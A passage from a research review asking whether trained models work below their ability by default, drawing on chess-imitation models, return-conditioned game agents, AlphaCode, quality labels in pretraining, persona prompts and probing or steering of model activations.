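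Outside measurements support the claim for the weakest model, Maia-1100. The book *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) gives it a Lichess rating of 1487 in blitz, a format in which each player has a few minutes for the whole game. *ChessArena* (2025), which uses the model as an opponent for language models, puts it at about 1600 on human chess sites. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024), by a separate team from ChessFormer's, made a more controlled comparison by pairing human players on Lichess with the Maia model closest to each player's rating. Against players rated about 1100, Maia performed at 1251. All three estimates are above 1100, but by widely different amounts, from about 150 to 500 points.

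The evidence conflicts for the strongest Maia model, which was trained on players rated 1900. In the same games, Maia performed at 2138 against opponents rated about 2500, for whom this model was the closest available version. But Lichess lists the model's public bot at 1686 in blitz, more than 200 points below the players it was trained on.

A bot's public rating is a poor measure here because it depends on who plays the bot and when. A contributor to the Lichess forum thread *why is there rating deflation on lichess* noted that all three public Maia bots had lost more than 100 points in three years, and took this as a sign that ratings had fallen across the site. Opponents might also have learned to exploit models that always play the same move in a given position. Adding 100 points to 1686 still leaves the bot below 1900, so drift of that size does not resolve the conflict. The format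 may matter too, since Maia's training games include slower ones, for which Lichess keeps separate ratings.

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg's tests of move prediction give some indirect support to the idea that averaging removes individual mistakes. The 1100 model was best at predicting players in the 1200 range, and the 1500 model at predicting those in the 1700 range, as expected if each model resembles a somewhat better player than those it learned from. But good moves were easier to predict than bad ones in the same tests, which could also push each model's best score towards stronger players.

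The evidence therefore supports the claim well for the weakest Maia but leaves it unsettled for the strongest. If Maia's benefit also shrinks at higher ratings, that would be consistent with ChessFormer's failure at 1500, but the Maia evidence is too uneven to confirm that it does.

### Strong players are harder to imitate

Zhang, Jacob and colleagues tested whether a model can learn to play like an expert, which is a different problem from removing errors from weak players' games. They trained Allie, a 355-million-parameter model, on 91 million human games, with roughly equal numbers at every skill level where possible. They put both players' ratings at the start of each game, so a user can ask Allie to play at a chosen level.

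Allie played games against people with its moves sampled at temperature one and its rating set to match the opponent's. It performed at 1134 against players rated about 1100, which is close to faithful imitation, but at only 2136 against players rated about 2500. Always choosing the most probable move, with the rating set to 2500, raised this to 2260. If Allie had imitated the strongest players faithfully, it would have matched them at temperature one.

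The researchers then let Allie search ahead by trying out sequences of moves, using its own move probabilities and estimate of who was winning, both learned from human games. It searched an average of 50 lines per move, with more on moves where it predicted that a person would think longer. With this search, it performed at 2528 against players rated about 2500. With the same average amount of search divided equally between moves, it performed at 2318.

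Without search, Allie seems to have a capacity limitation, since neither the label for expert play nor greedy decoding brought it to the expert level. Yet its weights contained enough knowledge to reach that level once a search procedure gave it more computation for each move. Whether this is a capacity limitation therefore depends on whether search counts as a reasonable way to use the model. For a deployed system it often does, but search needs an estimate of which positions are good, and many writing tasks have no reliable equivalent of that estimate.

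Allie also shows that a network of the same general kind as ChessFormer, reading only lists of moves, can play far above 1500. This does not establish why the third ChessFormer model stalled, because Allie had stronger players in its data, about seven times as many parameters and much longer training. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues found that doubling Allie's size had little effect on how well it predicted human moves, and concluded that the number of available games limited Allie more than its size did.

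A more recent result suggests that the strongest players are hard to imitate because their moves depend on calculation. *Matilda* (2026) adds information from a chess engine to Maia-3, a later model in the Maia family. This improved predictions of human moves by less than 1 per cent for players rated 2500 to 2800, but by 21.9 per cent for those above 3000. Only 105 players were in that highest group, so Maia-3 may have lacked examples as well as the ability to calculate. The study also measured prediction accuracy, which need not match playing strength.

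### Simulated experts with invented facts

A chess rating reduces a player's skill to one number, and you can't tell from it which mistakes players share. Abreu and colleagues avoided both problems by inventing their experts. They took a graph of real facts, such as where a person died, with about 25,000 entities and 54,500 links between them. They kept its structure but replaced every name with a fictional one. Each simulated expert believed some of the resulting facts and false versions of the others, and wrote short paragraphs stating its beliefs. The team fine-tuned GPT-2 and a one-billion-parameter Llama model, both already trained on ordinary text, rather than training models from scratch. Because the facts were fictional, the models could have learned them only from the experts' paragraphs.

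The first experiment tested whether a model can remove errors. A model trained on 100 experts, each of whom knew a random 20 per cent of the facts, answered over 80 per cent of questions correctly under greedy decoding. At temperature one, its accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert. On a typical question, about 20 experts give the correct answer and the other 80 scatter over many wrong ones, so the correct answer is the most common. The number of experts matters because each one repeats the same false belief whenever the subject comes up. A model trained on only one expert could not tell that expert's false beliefs from the true ones at any temperature.

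The chess results don't show whether limited capacity held a model back. Here, greedy decoding recovered most of the facts, so the model had clearly learned more than its output at temperature one suggested. This is the clearest case of a behavioural default in these experiments, but the conditions were favourable because the researchers made the errors independent.

The second experiment gave the experts specialities. The team divided the facts into 5,000 clusters, and each expert knew only 1 or 10 per cent of all facts. If $s$ is the expert's accuracy in a cluster, the expert wrote down a fact from that cluster with probability

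$$p=\alpha s+(1-\alpha)$$

At $\alpha=1$ experts write in proportion to what they know, and at $\alpha=0$ they write equally about everything. Accuracy rose with $\alpha$ over the tested range of 0.8 to 1, and came close to 100 per cent when there were enough experts.

At $\alpha=1$, the task is less demanding than it may appear. If an expert knows some clusters completely and others not at all, it never writes anything false, and the model only has to learn a set of true statements. The task is much harder at $\alpha=0.8$. An expert who knows 1 per cent of the facts still writes down a fifth of its beliefs about the rest, so only about 5 per cent of its statements are true. Abreu and colleagues present specialisation as a remedy for misconceptions that non-experts share, but in the procedure they describe, non-experts have randomly altered facts, as in the first experiment, rather than a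 shared error. How well the remedy works when most sources repeat the same mistake remains to be tested.

The third experiment tested whether the model could combine facts known to different experts, such as where a given person died and who governs that place. Each expert knew one cluster of facts and made no errors. To teach the model the form of the question, the training data included 80,000 combined facts that each fell within a single expert's knowledge. The test used combinations that required facts from more than one expert.

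The model answered 34 per cent of these correctly. No expert knew both halves of any answer, so a better comparison than the best source is to give the most common answer of the right type, regardless of the person, which scores about 20 per cent. Accuracy rose steadily as the team added combined examples to the training data. Rewriting the single facts in more varied language raised accuracy to 37 per cent, but rewriting the combined facts did not help.

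The model scored almost perfectly on the single facts, so missing knowledge cannot explain most of the failures. It struggled to combine the facts without writing anything down. When the team trained it to name the intermediate entity first, accuracy passed 60 per cent. Preliminary tests suggested that a larger model would help little. As with Allie, the weights held the necessary information, and the model used it better with more computation before the final answer. Both the training and the answer format changed, so the comparison does not show that a prompt alone would have been enough.

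All these experiments use small models and tasks whose answers a program can score. In most of them, the gain also depends on many sources giving exactly the same correct answer, such as a move or a name, which rarely happens with essays. The gains also do not show a model inventing a skill. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this about their own results, and Abreu and colleagues leave the discovery of new skills outside their framework.

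## Prompts and training labels that name a level of quality

The chess and invented-fact experiments needed a new model for every dataset. An easier test uses an existing model. The experimenter keeps the weights and the tasks fixed, changes only a cue about how good the work should be, and compares the scores. Suppose a model solves 40 per cent of a set of problems under a neutral heading and 55 per cent under a heading that labels the solution as an expert's. If the heading gives no help with the problems, the model could already do the better work, and the 15-point gain is evidence that it was defaulting to a lower level. If the score stays at 40 per cent, the model may lack the ability, or the cue may have failed to bring it out.

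A cue is most likely to work if it appeared as a label in the training data, because the model could then have learned what kind of work goes with it. Games are the clearest cases, since the final score gives every recorded game an exact label.

### Asking a game-playing model for a high score

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, trained a GPT-style network on recordings of other programs playing video games and controlling simulated robots. Before each action they inserted the return-to-go, which is the total reward that the player went on to collect:

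$$\hat R_t=\sum_{t'=t}^{T} r_{t'}$$

The network learns to predict the next action from this number and the recent events. To use it, an operator enters the total reward they want, and after each action the program subtracts the reward just earned.

Chen and colleagues ran the test described above by changing the requested total while keeping the weights fixed. The requested and achieved totals were highly correlated on every task, and on some, including Pong, they matched almost exactly. The same weights could therefore produce poor, middling or good play, depending on the total requested.

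The researchers also trained the same kind of network without the label, to imitate the recordings. Although this compares two separately trained models, it shows when a label helps. The scores below are averages over three simulated robots, on a scale where 100 is expert performance.

| Recordings | Plain imitation | Label requesting a high return |
|---|---|---|
| One middling player | 61.4 | 61.4 |
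| A learner's whole history, from beginner to middling | 22.9 | 62.0 |
| Half middling player, half expert | 58.7 | 100.8 |

The label made no difference on average when all the recordings came from one middling player, but it made a large difference when they included both good and bad play. The theory of a behavioural default predicts this, because a label can only select among the kinds of play in the data.

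In the Key-to-Door task, the player must pick up a key in one room to earn a reward two rooms later. Random play succeeds about 3 per cent of the time, so 1,000 random recordings contain roughly 30 successes. Plain imitation succeeded in 1.4 per cent of attempts, and the labelled model, when prompted for success, in 71.8 per cent. An imitator trained only on the successful recordings reached 69.9 per cent, so labelling the data worked about as well as discarding the failures. Labelling worked better than discarding when data was scarce. In each of four Atari video games, the labelled model beat an imitator trained on the best tenth of the recordings, probably because even poor games contain information about how a game works.

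Chen and colleagues also report that in some games, such as Seaquest, when they requested a higher total than any in the recordings, the model sometimes achieved one. It still played Seaquest poorly, scoring 2.5 on a scale where a professional player scores 100.

A user may not know what total to request. Lee, Nachum and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, had the model choose a target itself. Their network learned 41 Atari games from recordings of programs at every stage of learning, and it predicted the return as well as the action. At each step the system draws a return $R$ from the model's predictions after adding a bonus for high values:

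$$\log P(R\mid\text{game so far})+\kappa\,\frac{R-R_{\text{low}}}{R_{\text{high}}-R_{\text{low}}}$$

The model then draws an action suited to that return. With $\kappa=10$, the paper's setting, a return higher by a tenth of the range gets about 2.7 times the weight. The bonus shifts the target toward good outcomes, while the first term keeps it plausible for the position.

The model averaged 126 per cent of human level, leaving out the games with extreme scores, after training on recordings that averaged 101 per cent. It outscored a model trained by plain imitation in 31 of the 41 games. Lee and colleagues also compared its three best attempts at each game with the best recorded score and found large improvements in a number of games. This suggests that the model sometimes exceeded its best source as well as the typical level. However, both sides of this comparison are top scores, which partly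 reflect luck, and the researchers trained the model only once because of the cost.

### When a request for high quality fails

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, worked out what such a request does in theory. Let $\beta(a\mid s)$ be the probability that the recorded players chose action $a$ in situation $s$. With unlimited data and a perfect learner, a request for return $g$ changes this to

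$$\pi(a\mid s,g)=\beta(a\mid s)\,\frac{P_\beta(g\mid s,a)}{P_\beta(g\mid s)}$$

The model gives each action a probability proportional to how often it preceded the requested result. This follows from Bayes' rule, as in the mixture of novices and experts, with the return in place of the author's skill.

A model asked for a high result can copy choices that were lucky rather than good. Suppose half the recorded players took a guaranteed reward of 0.9, and half took a gamble that pays 1 a tenth of the time and otherwise nothing. Only gamblers ever earned 1, so a model trained on these records and asked for a return of 1 always gambles, and averages 0.1. If asked for 0.9, it would take the guaranteed reward. Brandfonbrener and colleagues also construct a case in which no requested return leads to the best choice. A quality label on text can have the same fault if luck helps decide who earns it,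 as it does with prizes and popularity.

Their main theorem bounds the gap between the return requested and the average return obtained:

$$\text{gap}\le\epsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha}+2\right)H^2$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the largest chance that an action has an unusual outcome, $\alpha$ is the smallest share of recordings from any starting point that earned the requested return, and $H$ is the number of steps. If outcomes are certain and some recordings reached the target, the gap is zero. The theorem also assumes that the requested return drops by the amount of each reward as it arrives, as it does in Chen and colleagues' procedure.

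With limited data, the rarity of useful recordings is an obstacle even if nothing depends on chance. In one example from the analysis, the share of recordings that would teach the right choice is at most $10^{-H/2}$ for a task of $H$ steps, or one in ten billion for 20 steps. Even with infinite data, the method cannot in general join the good first half of one recording to the good second half of another, because the label describes the whole run. In experiments, methods that estimate the value of each step separately did better on most benchmark datasets. The labelled models did well where the recordings were good but imperfect.

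A model can therefore fail to produce expert work when asked for it, even if its training data contains all the parts of that work. The chess model Allie, which used players' ratings as labels, also fell short of the strongest players until it was given more computation through search. In both cases, the label's failure is weak evidence about what the network could do with another method.

### Labels for correct programs

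*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) describes a DeepMind model fine-tuned on correct and incorrect solutions to programming contest problems. A line above each problem stated whether the solution was correct, and the researchers always used the "correct" line when generating programs. Other lines gave the programming language, the topic and the problem's rating.

Adding the correctness label raised the share of problems solved from 6.8 to 10.6 per cent when the system generated 1,000 programs per problem and submitted ten. When it generated a million, the label raised the share only from 22.4 to 23.2 per cent, and the confidence intervals overlapped. A sample that large apparently already includes most of the solutions that the label would have made more common.

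This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the cue, because the same step also trained the model to judge whether a solution was correct, which may have improved its programming regardless of the prompt. A cleaner test changed the line in the prompt after training. Stating that the solution was incorrect lowered the score when the system could submit only ten programs, but had no such effect when it could submit all of them. Removing the line lowered both scores slightly, but not significantly. So a cue saying the solution was incorrect could make AlphaCode's selected programs worse, but most of its ability was available without a cue. The gain from 6.8 to 10.6 per cent is better evidence that the training method was useful than that the model already had much more skill than it showed.

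The rating label gives the difficulty of the problem, but a tester could easily mistake it for a measure of skill. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* reports that an easier rating generally led to more solved problems than a harder one, and that choosing ratings at random did about as well as any fixed value. Hard ratings were relatively more useful on hard problems. A tester who mistook the rating for a measure of skill would have concluded that asking for better work made the model worse.

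### Quality and source labels in pretraining

Developers can also attach labels during the original training. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) compared five ways of using automatic scores in pretraining. The best one placed a "good" or "bad" marker before each sentence or line of code, depending on whether its score passed a threshold. After training, the developer starts each prompt with the "good" marker. The model followed people's preferences much better than one trained normally and corrected afterwards, and it did as well on other tasks as a model with ordinary pretraining.

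The scores measured toxic language, personal information and conformity to a Python style guide. The experiment therefore shows that a label can separate two kinds of conduct the model has learned, but not two levels of skill, since a program can follow the style guide and still give the wrong answer. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), a later version of the work, also reports that the model did worse on a measure of how far it had moved from GPT-3. The researchers suspected that ordinary text had become unfamiliar to the model because it lacks the markers.

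That suspicion matters for any test on a model trained with labels. If unlabeled text is unfamiliar to the model, removing the label may lower its score for a reason unrelated to quality, and the tester will overestimate what the label adds. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found a related effect in artificial languages whose hidden rules the researchers knew. Models trained with descriptive labels were worse than models trained without them at inferring a text's hidden features from a short prompt. With a long prompt, they inferred those features about equally well and did better on the paper's tasks. Comparing the "good" and "bad" labels avoids some of this problem, because the model was trained on both.

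Most follow-up work uses labels to make training more efficient. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) trained models of 600 million to 8 billion parameters on text labelled with its source, then briefly on unlabelled text. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) compared web addresses, topics and quality scores as labels, and found that adding the address made prediction error fall faster during training. It included a control with empty label markers because any fixed prefix might change how a model learns.

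*Beyond URLs* (2025) found that a model trained with detailed quality scores or topic labels needed 60 billion tokens to match ordinary training on 100 billion, while coarse labels made no noticeable difference. This is a reason for caution about prompt tests, which often use a cue as coarse as the word "expert". The gain provides little evidence about whether models merely default to the typical level of their training data, because the researchers left the label empty during evaluation. The labels had helped the models learn, and the improvement appeared without a prompt asking for quality.

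By 2026 developers had applied the practice to large models. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes one whose training text carried readable labels for content type, language, domain and source. Users of such a model might in principle request the style of a good source by including its label in the prompt. Testing whether this improves the quality of the output would require varying the label in prompts to the trained model, as the AlphaCode team did with its own model.

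### Cues that were never labels

Ordinary text has no explicit quality labels, but it contains hints about quality. *StarCoder* (Li, Ben Allal and colleagues, 2023) describes an open code model that scored higher on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, when the prompt began with a file name for a solution and a comment announcing the correct implementation. The weights were the same and the prefix contained no programming advice, so the gain is good evidence that the model's lower score without the prefix reflected a default rather than a limit.

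StarCoder's developers had noticed that the model sometimes left a placeholder where the answer should go, as exercise files on the web do. A prefix that marks the file as a solution makes a placeholder less likely, so it could raise the score without making any finished program better. The default it changed may therefore have been leaving placeholders rather than writing mediocre programs. A tester could separate the two effects by counting placeholders and then comparing the quality of the remaining programs.

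The worked examples in the Codex test gave the model more information about quality than StarCoder's prefix did, because they showed careful or careless code at length. Only the gain from good examples over no examples is evidence about whether the model defaults to a level below its best, since buggy examples could also lower the performance of a model that usually works at its best. Even that gain could have another cause, because correct examples can show the model what format to use as well as what standard to meet.

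A cue can describe the reader instead of the writer. Perez, Ringer and colleagues found in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022) that some models answered less accurately when users presented themselves as uneducated. The questions were the same, so missing knowledge cannot explain the difference. The models may have predicted the kind of answer such a user usually receives, or learned in post-training that such users accept common misconceptions. Either way, a test that used only the uneducated user's introduction would have underestimated what the models could do.

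### Why expert personas often do nothing

Most careful tests on factual questions have found that telling a model it is an expert doesn't help, although it should if hints about quality matter. Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2024), in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, tried many roles on several families of models and found no general improvement over a prompt with no role. Choosing the best role for each question afterwards raised accuracy, but they found no reliable way to choose it beforehand. Chance variation would produce the same pattern, because if a model gives enough slightly different answers to a question, one of them will often be right.

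Later results are similar. *Playing Pretend* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) tested models on difficult multiple-choice questions and found that an expert role matched to the subject did not significantly improve most models' scores. Roles with little knowledge, such as a young child, generally lowered scores. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo and colleagues, 2025) reported slightly more favourable results for expert roles, which usually helped or made no significant difference. Irrelevant details in a role's description could lower performance sharply.

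At least three explanations fit a null result, and they lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | Effect of an expert cue | Effect of a beginner cue | What would support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-training already set a high standard | Little or none | The score falls | The expert cue helps the base model from which developers made the assistant |
| The cue is uninformative | None | None, if it is equally vague | A richer cue, such as good worked examples, raises the score |
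| The ability is missing | None | The score may fall | Rich cues, a modest number of samples and light training fail as well |

The results for low-knowledge roles are evidence against the idea that roles simply have no effect on models. They are consistent with the view that post-training has already set the standard, since an assistant trained to give correct answers would gain little from being given an expert role but could still follow an instruction to answer like a child. They are equally consistent with missing ability. A model that lacks the relevant chemistry knowledge can't gain it from the role of a chemist, although playing a toddler can still make its answers worse. The later section on deployed models discusses how far current assistants will go in imitating weaker people.

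An expert role may also be uninformative because novices can claim expertise too, as in the mixture model. Good worked examples are harder for a novice to produce, so they should be a stronger cue, and the Codex result is consistent with this. But Codex had not been trained as an assistant, which could also explain its sensitivity. Testing both cues on a base model and on the assistant made from it would separate the two explanations.

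Given these null results, adding "you are an expert" to a question is unlikely to improve a modern assistant's factual accuracy. The results are weaker evidence that the assistant already answers as accurately as it can, and that question is still open.

### Estimating tendencies separately from capabilities

Comparing prompts one pair at a time gives no common scale for what a model tends to do and what it can do. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, offer a statistical model with that aim. It extends item response theory, the method by which examiners estimate a candidate's ability and a question's difficulty together. In the standard version, the chance of success rises steadily with ability $\theta$:

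$$P(\text{success})=\sigma\big(a(\theta-b)\big)$$

Here $b$ is the difficulty, $a$ controls how sharply the curve rises, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which climbs from 0 to 1.

A tendency can do harm in either direction. Offered a certain \$10, a 50 per cent chance of \$30 or a 1 per cent chance of \$500, a program that maximises its expected winnings should take the second option, which is worth \$15 on average. A timid program takes the \$10 and a reckless one the long shot. The researchers therefore give each question an ideal band from $b_l$ to $b_u$, and multiply a rising curve by a falling one:

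$$P(\text{success})=A\,\sigma\big(a(\theta-b_l)\big)\,\sigma\big(a(b_u-\theta)\big)$$

Now $\theta$ is the strength of the tendency, and $A$ scales the curve so that success is certain in the middle of the band. The curve is steeper for narrow bands, so that the chance of success stays near one half at the edges.

To measure tendencies, the researchers wrote easy questions, which models should seldom fail for lack of ability. They gave twelve language models system prompts at seven strengths, ranging from a strong push in one direction to a strong push in the other, and estimated $\theta$ at each. The tendencies tested were preference for red or blue, attitude to risk, introversion, and answering questions beyond the model's knowledge. In most cases the estimate followed the prompt closely, with a correlation of at least 0.9, but a few models followed the prompts less closely, including one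 with a correlation of only 0.12 for introversion.

The researchers next tested whether tendencies help predict which questions a model will get right, and found that they help a little. On six existing benchmarks, they trained one predictor on the capabilities that each question requires and another on both those capabilities and tendencies. They scored each predictor by how often it ranked a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so guessing would score 0.5. On benchmarks left out of training, adding tendencies raised the score by 0.019 on average, with gains for ten of twelve models. On new questions from benchmarks used in training, the average gain was only 0.0015, which could be chance.

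None of the four tendencies is toward typical or excellent work, and the framework would have trouble with one that was. On most tasks, aiming for better work never does harm, so the band has no upper edge. As $b_u$ grows without limit, the falling curve disappears and the formula becomes the standard one for capability. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues present this as an advantage, since one framework covers both tendencies and capabilities. It is a limitation for studying defaults, because a language model that works below its ability by default would produce the same kind of curve as one that can't do better. Separating the two would still require a cue that changes the standard of work while ability stays fixed.

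### Controls for a sound test

Any text added to a prompt may change a model's score, through its length, its position or the format it suggests. A test of an expert cue therefore also needs an irrelevant cue of equal length, such as a remark about the weather. If a model scores 50 with no cue, 54 with the irrelevant cue and 56 with the expert cue, only two of the six points gained can be due to the mention of expertise. The irrelevant cue should not imply anything about the writer or the reader, since even trivial details could affect scores in the persona tests.

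Including a cue for low quality, such as "beginner", tests whether the model responds to cues about quality. If neither "expert" nor "beginner" changes the score, the cues are probably too weak to test anything. If only "beginner" does, the model responds to the cue, but the experimenter still has to find out whether the upper limit comes from ability or from a standard already set in post-training. Testing several levels, as in the work on tendencies, is better than testing two, because a score that rises with each level is harder to attribute to an accident of wording.

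The number of questions limits what a null result can exclude. At around 50 per cent accuracy, the difference between two separate sets of 200 answers has a standard error of five percentage points, so a real gain of five points could easily go unnoticed. With 2,000 answers in each set, the standard error falls to about 1.6 points. Asking the same questions under both cues and comparing the answers pair by pair usually reduces the standard error further.

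Testing several wordings makes it less likely that one clumsy phrase will lead an experimenter to dismiss a good idea, but reporting only the best result can make an ineffective idea look useful. If 20 wordings have no effect and each is tried on 200 questions with a true accuracy of 50 per cent, the highest score will be about 57 per cent on average, assuming the scores vary independently. The experimenter should choose the wording on one set of tasks and measure its effect on another, where a lead due to luck will disappear.

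## Knowledge measured inside the model

When prompting doesn't settle whether a model lacks an ability, researchers with access to its weights can check whether its activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer, contain the information needed for a better one. They can also alter the activations slightly and see whether the output improves.

Suppose a chess model leaves its queen where the opponent can take it, but the threat can be detected in the model's activations, and a small internal change makes it move the queen to safety. Inability is then a poor explanation for the blunder, because the model already had the information and almost everything it needed to act on it. This conclusion depends on both findings, and on the change being too small to have taught the model the move.

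### Probes, steering and sparse autoencoders

A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads a property from a model's activations. For a yes-or-no property, it estimates the probability as

$$p=\sigma(w\cdot x+b)$$

where $x$ is the list of activations and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The probe learns the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ from labelled examples, while the model's own weights stay fixed. Because a probe can only add up weighted activations, success on new examples suggests that the model itself did most of the work of computing the property.

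Steering changes the activations instead of reading them. The experimenter adds a vector $v$, multiplied by a strength $\alpha$:

$$x'=x+\alpha v$$

One way to find $v$ is to average the model's activations over each of two kinds of text and take the difference.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that converts the model's activations into a much longer list of numbers, called features, most of which are zero for any given input. It learns to reconstruct the original activations from this list. Some features correspond to a recognisable concept, such as a threatened piece. An experimenter can amplify those features and put the reconstructed activations back into the model.

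### A skill vector in a chess model

In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained two GPT-style models, with 8 and 16 layers, on 16 million Lichess games. The models received the moves one character at a time, without the players' ratings. A probe on the 16-layer model distinguished players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050 with 90.5 per cent accuracy. The model apparently learned to estimate skill because the estimate helps predict the next move, as expected when the training data mixes novices and experts.

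To make a skill vector, Karvonen averaged the activations separately over 2,000 games by strong players and 2,000 by weak players, then subtracted the weak players' average from the strong players'. Each model then played 5,000 games against the weakest level of Stockfish in each condition. Some games began from the standard position and others after 20 random moves. The table gives win rates, with a draw counting as half a win.

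| Model and starting position | No change | Skill vector added | Skill vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, standard | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 8 layers, standard | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 16 layers, after 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| 8 layers, after 20 random moves | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

By the standard Elo formula, adding the vector improved the 16-layer model by about 230 rating points in games that began after random moves, but by only about 23 in games from the standard starting position.

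The large gain is consistent with the model defaulting to weak play rather than being limited to it. Twenty random moves look like the play of very weak players, and Karvonen's skill probe classified 99.4 per cent of 4,000 such games as low-skill. A model that predicts the next move in such a game should predict a weak one. The vector shifted the model's estimate of skill without adding any information about the position, and the win rate more than doubled. The win rate remained below its level in standard games, perhaps because the random moves also produced unfamiliar positions.

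The small gain is consistent with a limit on the model's capacity. The games in the training data had an average rating of 1690. Karvonen puts the Stockfish opponent at about 1300, so a win rate of 69.6 per cent implies that the model played at about 1440. If the model can't find moves as good as those it was trained to predict, a push towards stronger play can add little. The comparison is rough because Stockfish and Lichess ratings use different scales. If the opponent was as strong as the weakest Stockfish setting in the ChessFormer tests, which Zhang and colleagues put at 1552 on Lichess, the model played at about the average of its data. Even then, a push towards expert play barely raised it above that average. The vector's success after random moves makes it less likely that the gain was small because the vector was too weak.

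Karvonen tried several strengths and choices of layer and reports the best result, so luck may explain part of the 2.7-point gain, but it can't explain a gain of 26.5 points. Like the buggy examples given to Codex, however, the larger gain shows only that a context can push a model below its usual level.

### The same position at different ratings

*Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) studied Maia-2, a successor to the Maia models that uses one network for all skill levels. Its input is a chess position and the two players' ratings, sorted into 11 groups from below 1100 to 2000 and above. With the position and the weights fixed, changing a rating can change the model's move from a blunder to the best move. The researchers wanted to know whether a low rating removes chess knowledge from the activations or changes how the network uses that knowledge.

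The researchers began with probes for 172 chess concepts that a program can check from the board. These include whether a knight attacks two more valuable pieces at once and whether a given piece has more attackers than defenders. The probes were right about 96 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Accuracy for a typical concept varied by only about 0.6 percentage points across the rating settings. A probe trained at the highest setting was still about 93 per cent accurate at the lowest. Nearly all of this information was therefore still present at the low setting, in nearly the same form.

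The team then collected 1.15 million positions in which Maia-2 blunders at the lowest rating setting but finds the best move at some higher setting and at every setting above that. They retrained only the output layer, which converts 1,024 activations into a score for each possible move and holds 8.2 per cent of the model's parameters. The retrained layer could therefore only reweight what the activations already contained. They trained a separate copy for each of 71 concepts that had enough suitable positions, with the best move as the target at every rating setting.

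Finally, the team used a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features. They amplified the features most closely associated with each concept and, as a control, amplified randomly chosen features in the same way. The table shows how often the model chose the best move in positions not used for training.

| Rating setting | Unchanged | Random features amplified | Concept features amplified | Output layer retrained |
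|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 14.4% | 16.3% | 42.7% | 82.8% |
| 1200–1399 | 44.3% | 45.6% | 57.3% | 85.4% |
| 1400–1599 | 62.1% | 62.9% | 69.8% | 87.0% |
| 1600–1799 | 77.9% | 78.1% | 81.9% | 88.3% |
| 1800–1999 | 89.4% | 89.4% | 90.7% | 91.2% |

The retrained layer might have succeeded only because it had learned to decode the low-rating activations. To test this, the team trained another version solely on activations from the highest setting. It still chose the best move 80.0 per cent of the time in the lowest band. The activations at low and high ratings must therefore be similar enough for one readout to work on both. The results for amplified features are weaker, but they didn't require retraining Maia-2, and the comparison with random features shows that disturbing the network isn't enough to produce the gain.

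### How far the Maia-2 result reaches

The experiments use only positions that Maia-2 solves at a high rating, so the selection guarantees that the network can find the move. The experiments add evidence about why it fails at a low rating. They can't show how often weak play in general comes from unused knowledge, because they exclude positions that Maia-2 gets wrong at every setting, which is where a capacity limitation would appear. The selection also exaggerates the starting gap, because accuracy at the very lowest setting is zero by construction, which pulls down the 14.4 per cent figure for the lowest band.

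The separate output layers also receive a hint, because the best moves in each layer's training and test positions all involve the same concept. For example, one layer covers positions in which an opposing piece on the square e5 has too few defenders, and the best move deals with that weakness, usually by capturing on e5. The layer could score well partly by learning to favour captures on that square, although it would still have to pick the right piece to capture with. Layers trained on one concept did worse than the unchanged model on other concepts in every band but the lowest. Jiao and colleagues interpret this as evidence that each layer draws on knowledge specific to its concept, but a learned shortcut would produce the same result. Training only on high-rating activations doesn't rule out the shortcut, since a preference for captures on e5 would carry over to low ratings too. A single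 layer trained on all the concepts together would be a better test. Feature steering involves a similar hint, because the researchers decide which concept to amplify.

Maia-2's design makes the stable probe results less surprising. One part of the network analyses the board before the ratings have any effect, and the ratings then change only how later layers combine the results, so facts about the current board would be hard to lose. An ordinary language model does not separate processing the problem from responding to the author's skill in this way.

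The concepts are also static, meaning a program can check each one without looking at any future move. Of the 172 concepts, 128 concern attackers and defenders of a single square. Strong play also depends on calculating several moves ahead, and a low rating might weaken that calculation without weakening the network's knowledge of static facts. In the earlier results, Allie needed search to match the strongest players, which suggests that a chess network is most likely to be limited in calculation.

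Maia-2 receives the rating as an input, while a language model usually has to infer the author's skill from the text. This difference is smaller for Karvonen's model, which inferred skill from the moves alone and played worse when it inferred a weak player. The two studies are good evidence that imitation can teach a network to play below its ability when the context suggests a weak player. Neither shows that the same mechanism keeps language models at the typical level of their data.

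### Facts that a model encodes but does not state

The closest work on language models concerns facts, which are easier to check than the quality of an essay. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measured whether three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters encode more facts than they express. They used about 1,700 questions on who married whom, who wrote a book, which company made a product and which label represents a musician. For each question they collected 1,000 sampled answers and, if it was missing, the correct one. They then scored every answer in several ways and calculated

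$$K=\frac{\text{pairs in which the correct answer scores higher}}{\text{all pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer}}$$

An uninformative scoring method gives a $K$ of about one half, and a perfect one gives 1. Three of the scores are external, meaning they use only the model's output: the probability of writing the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability of replying "True" when asked whether the answer is right. The fourth is internal and comes from a linear probe on the model's activations. The researchers say that a model has hidden knowledge if an internal score has a higher $K$ than every external one.

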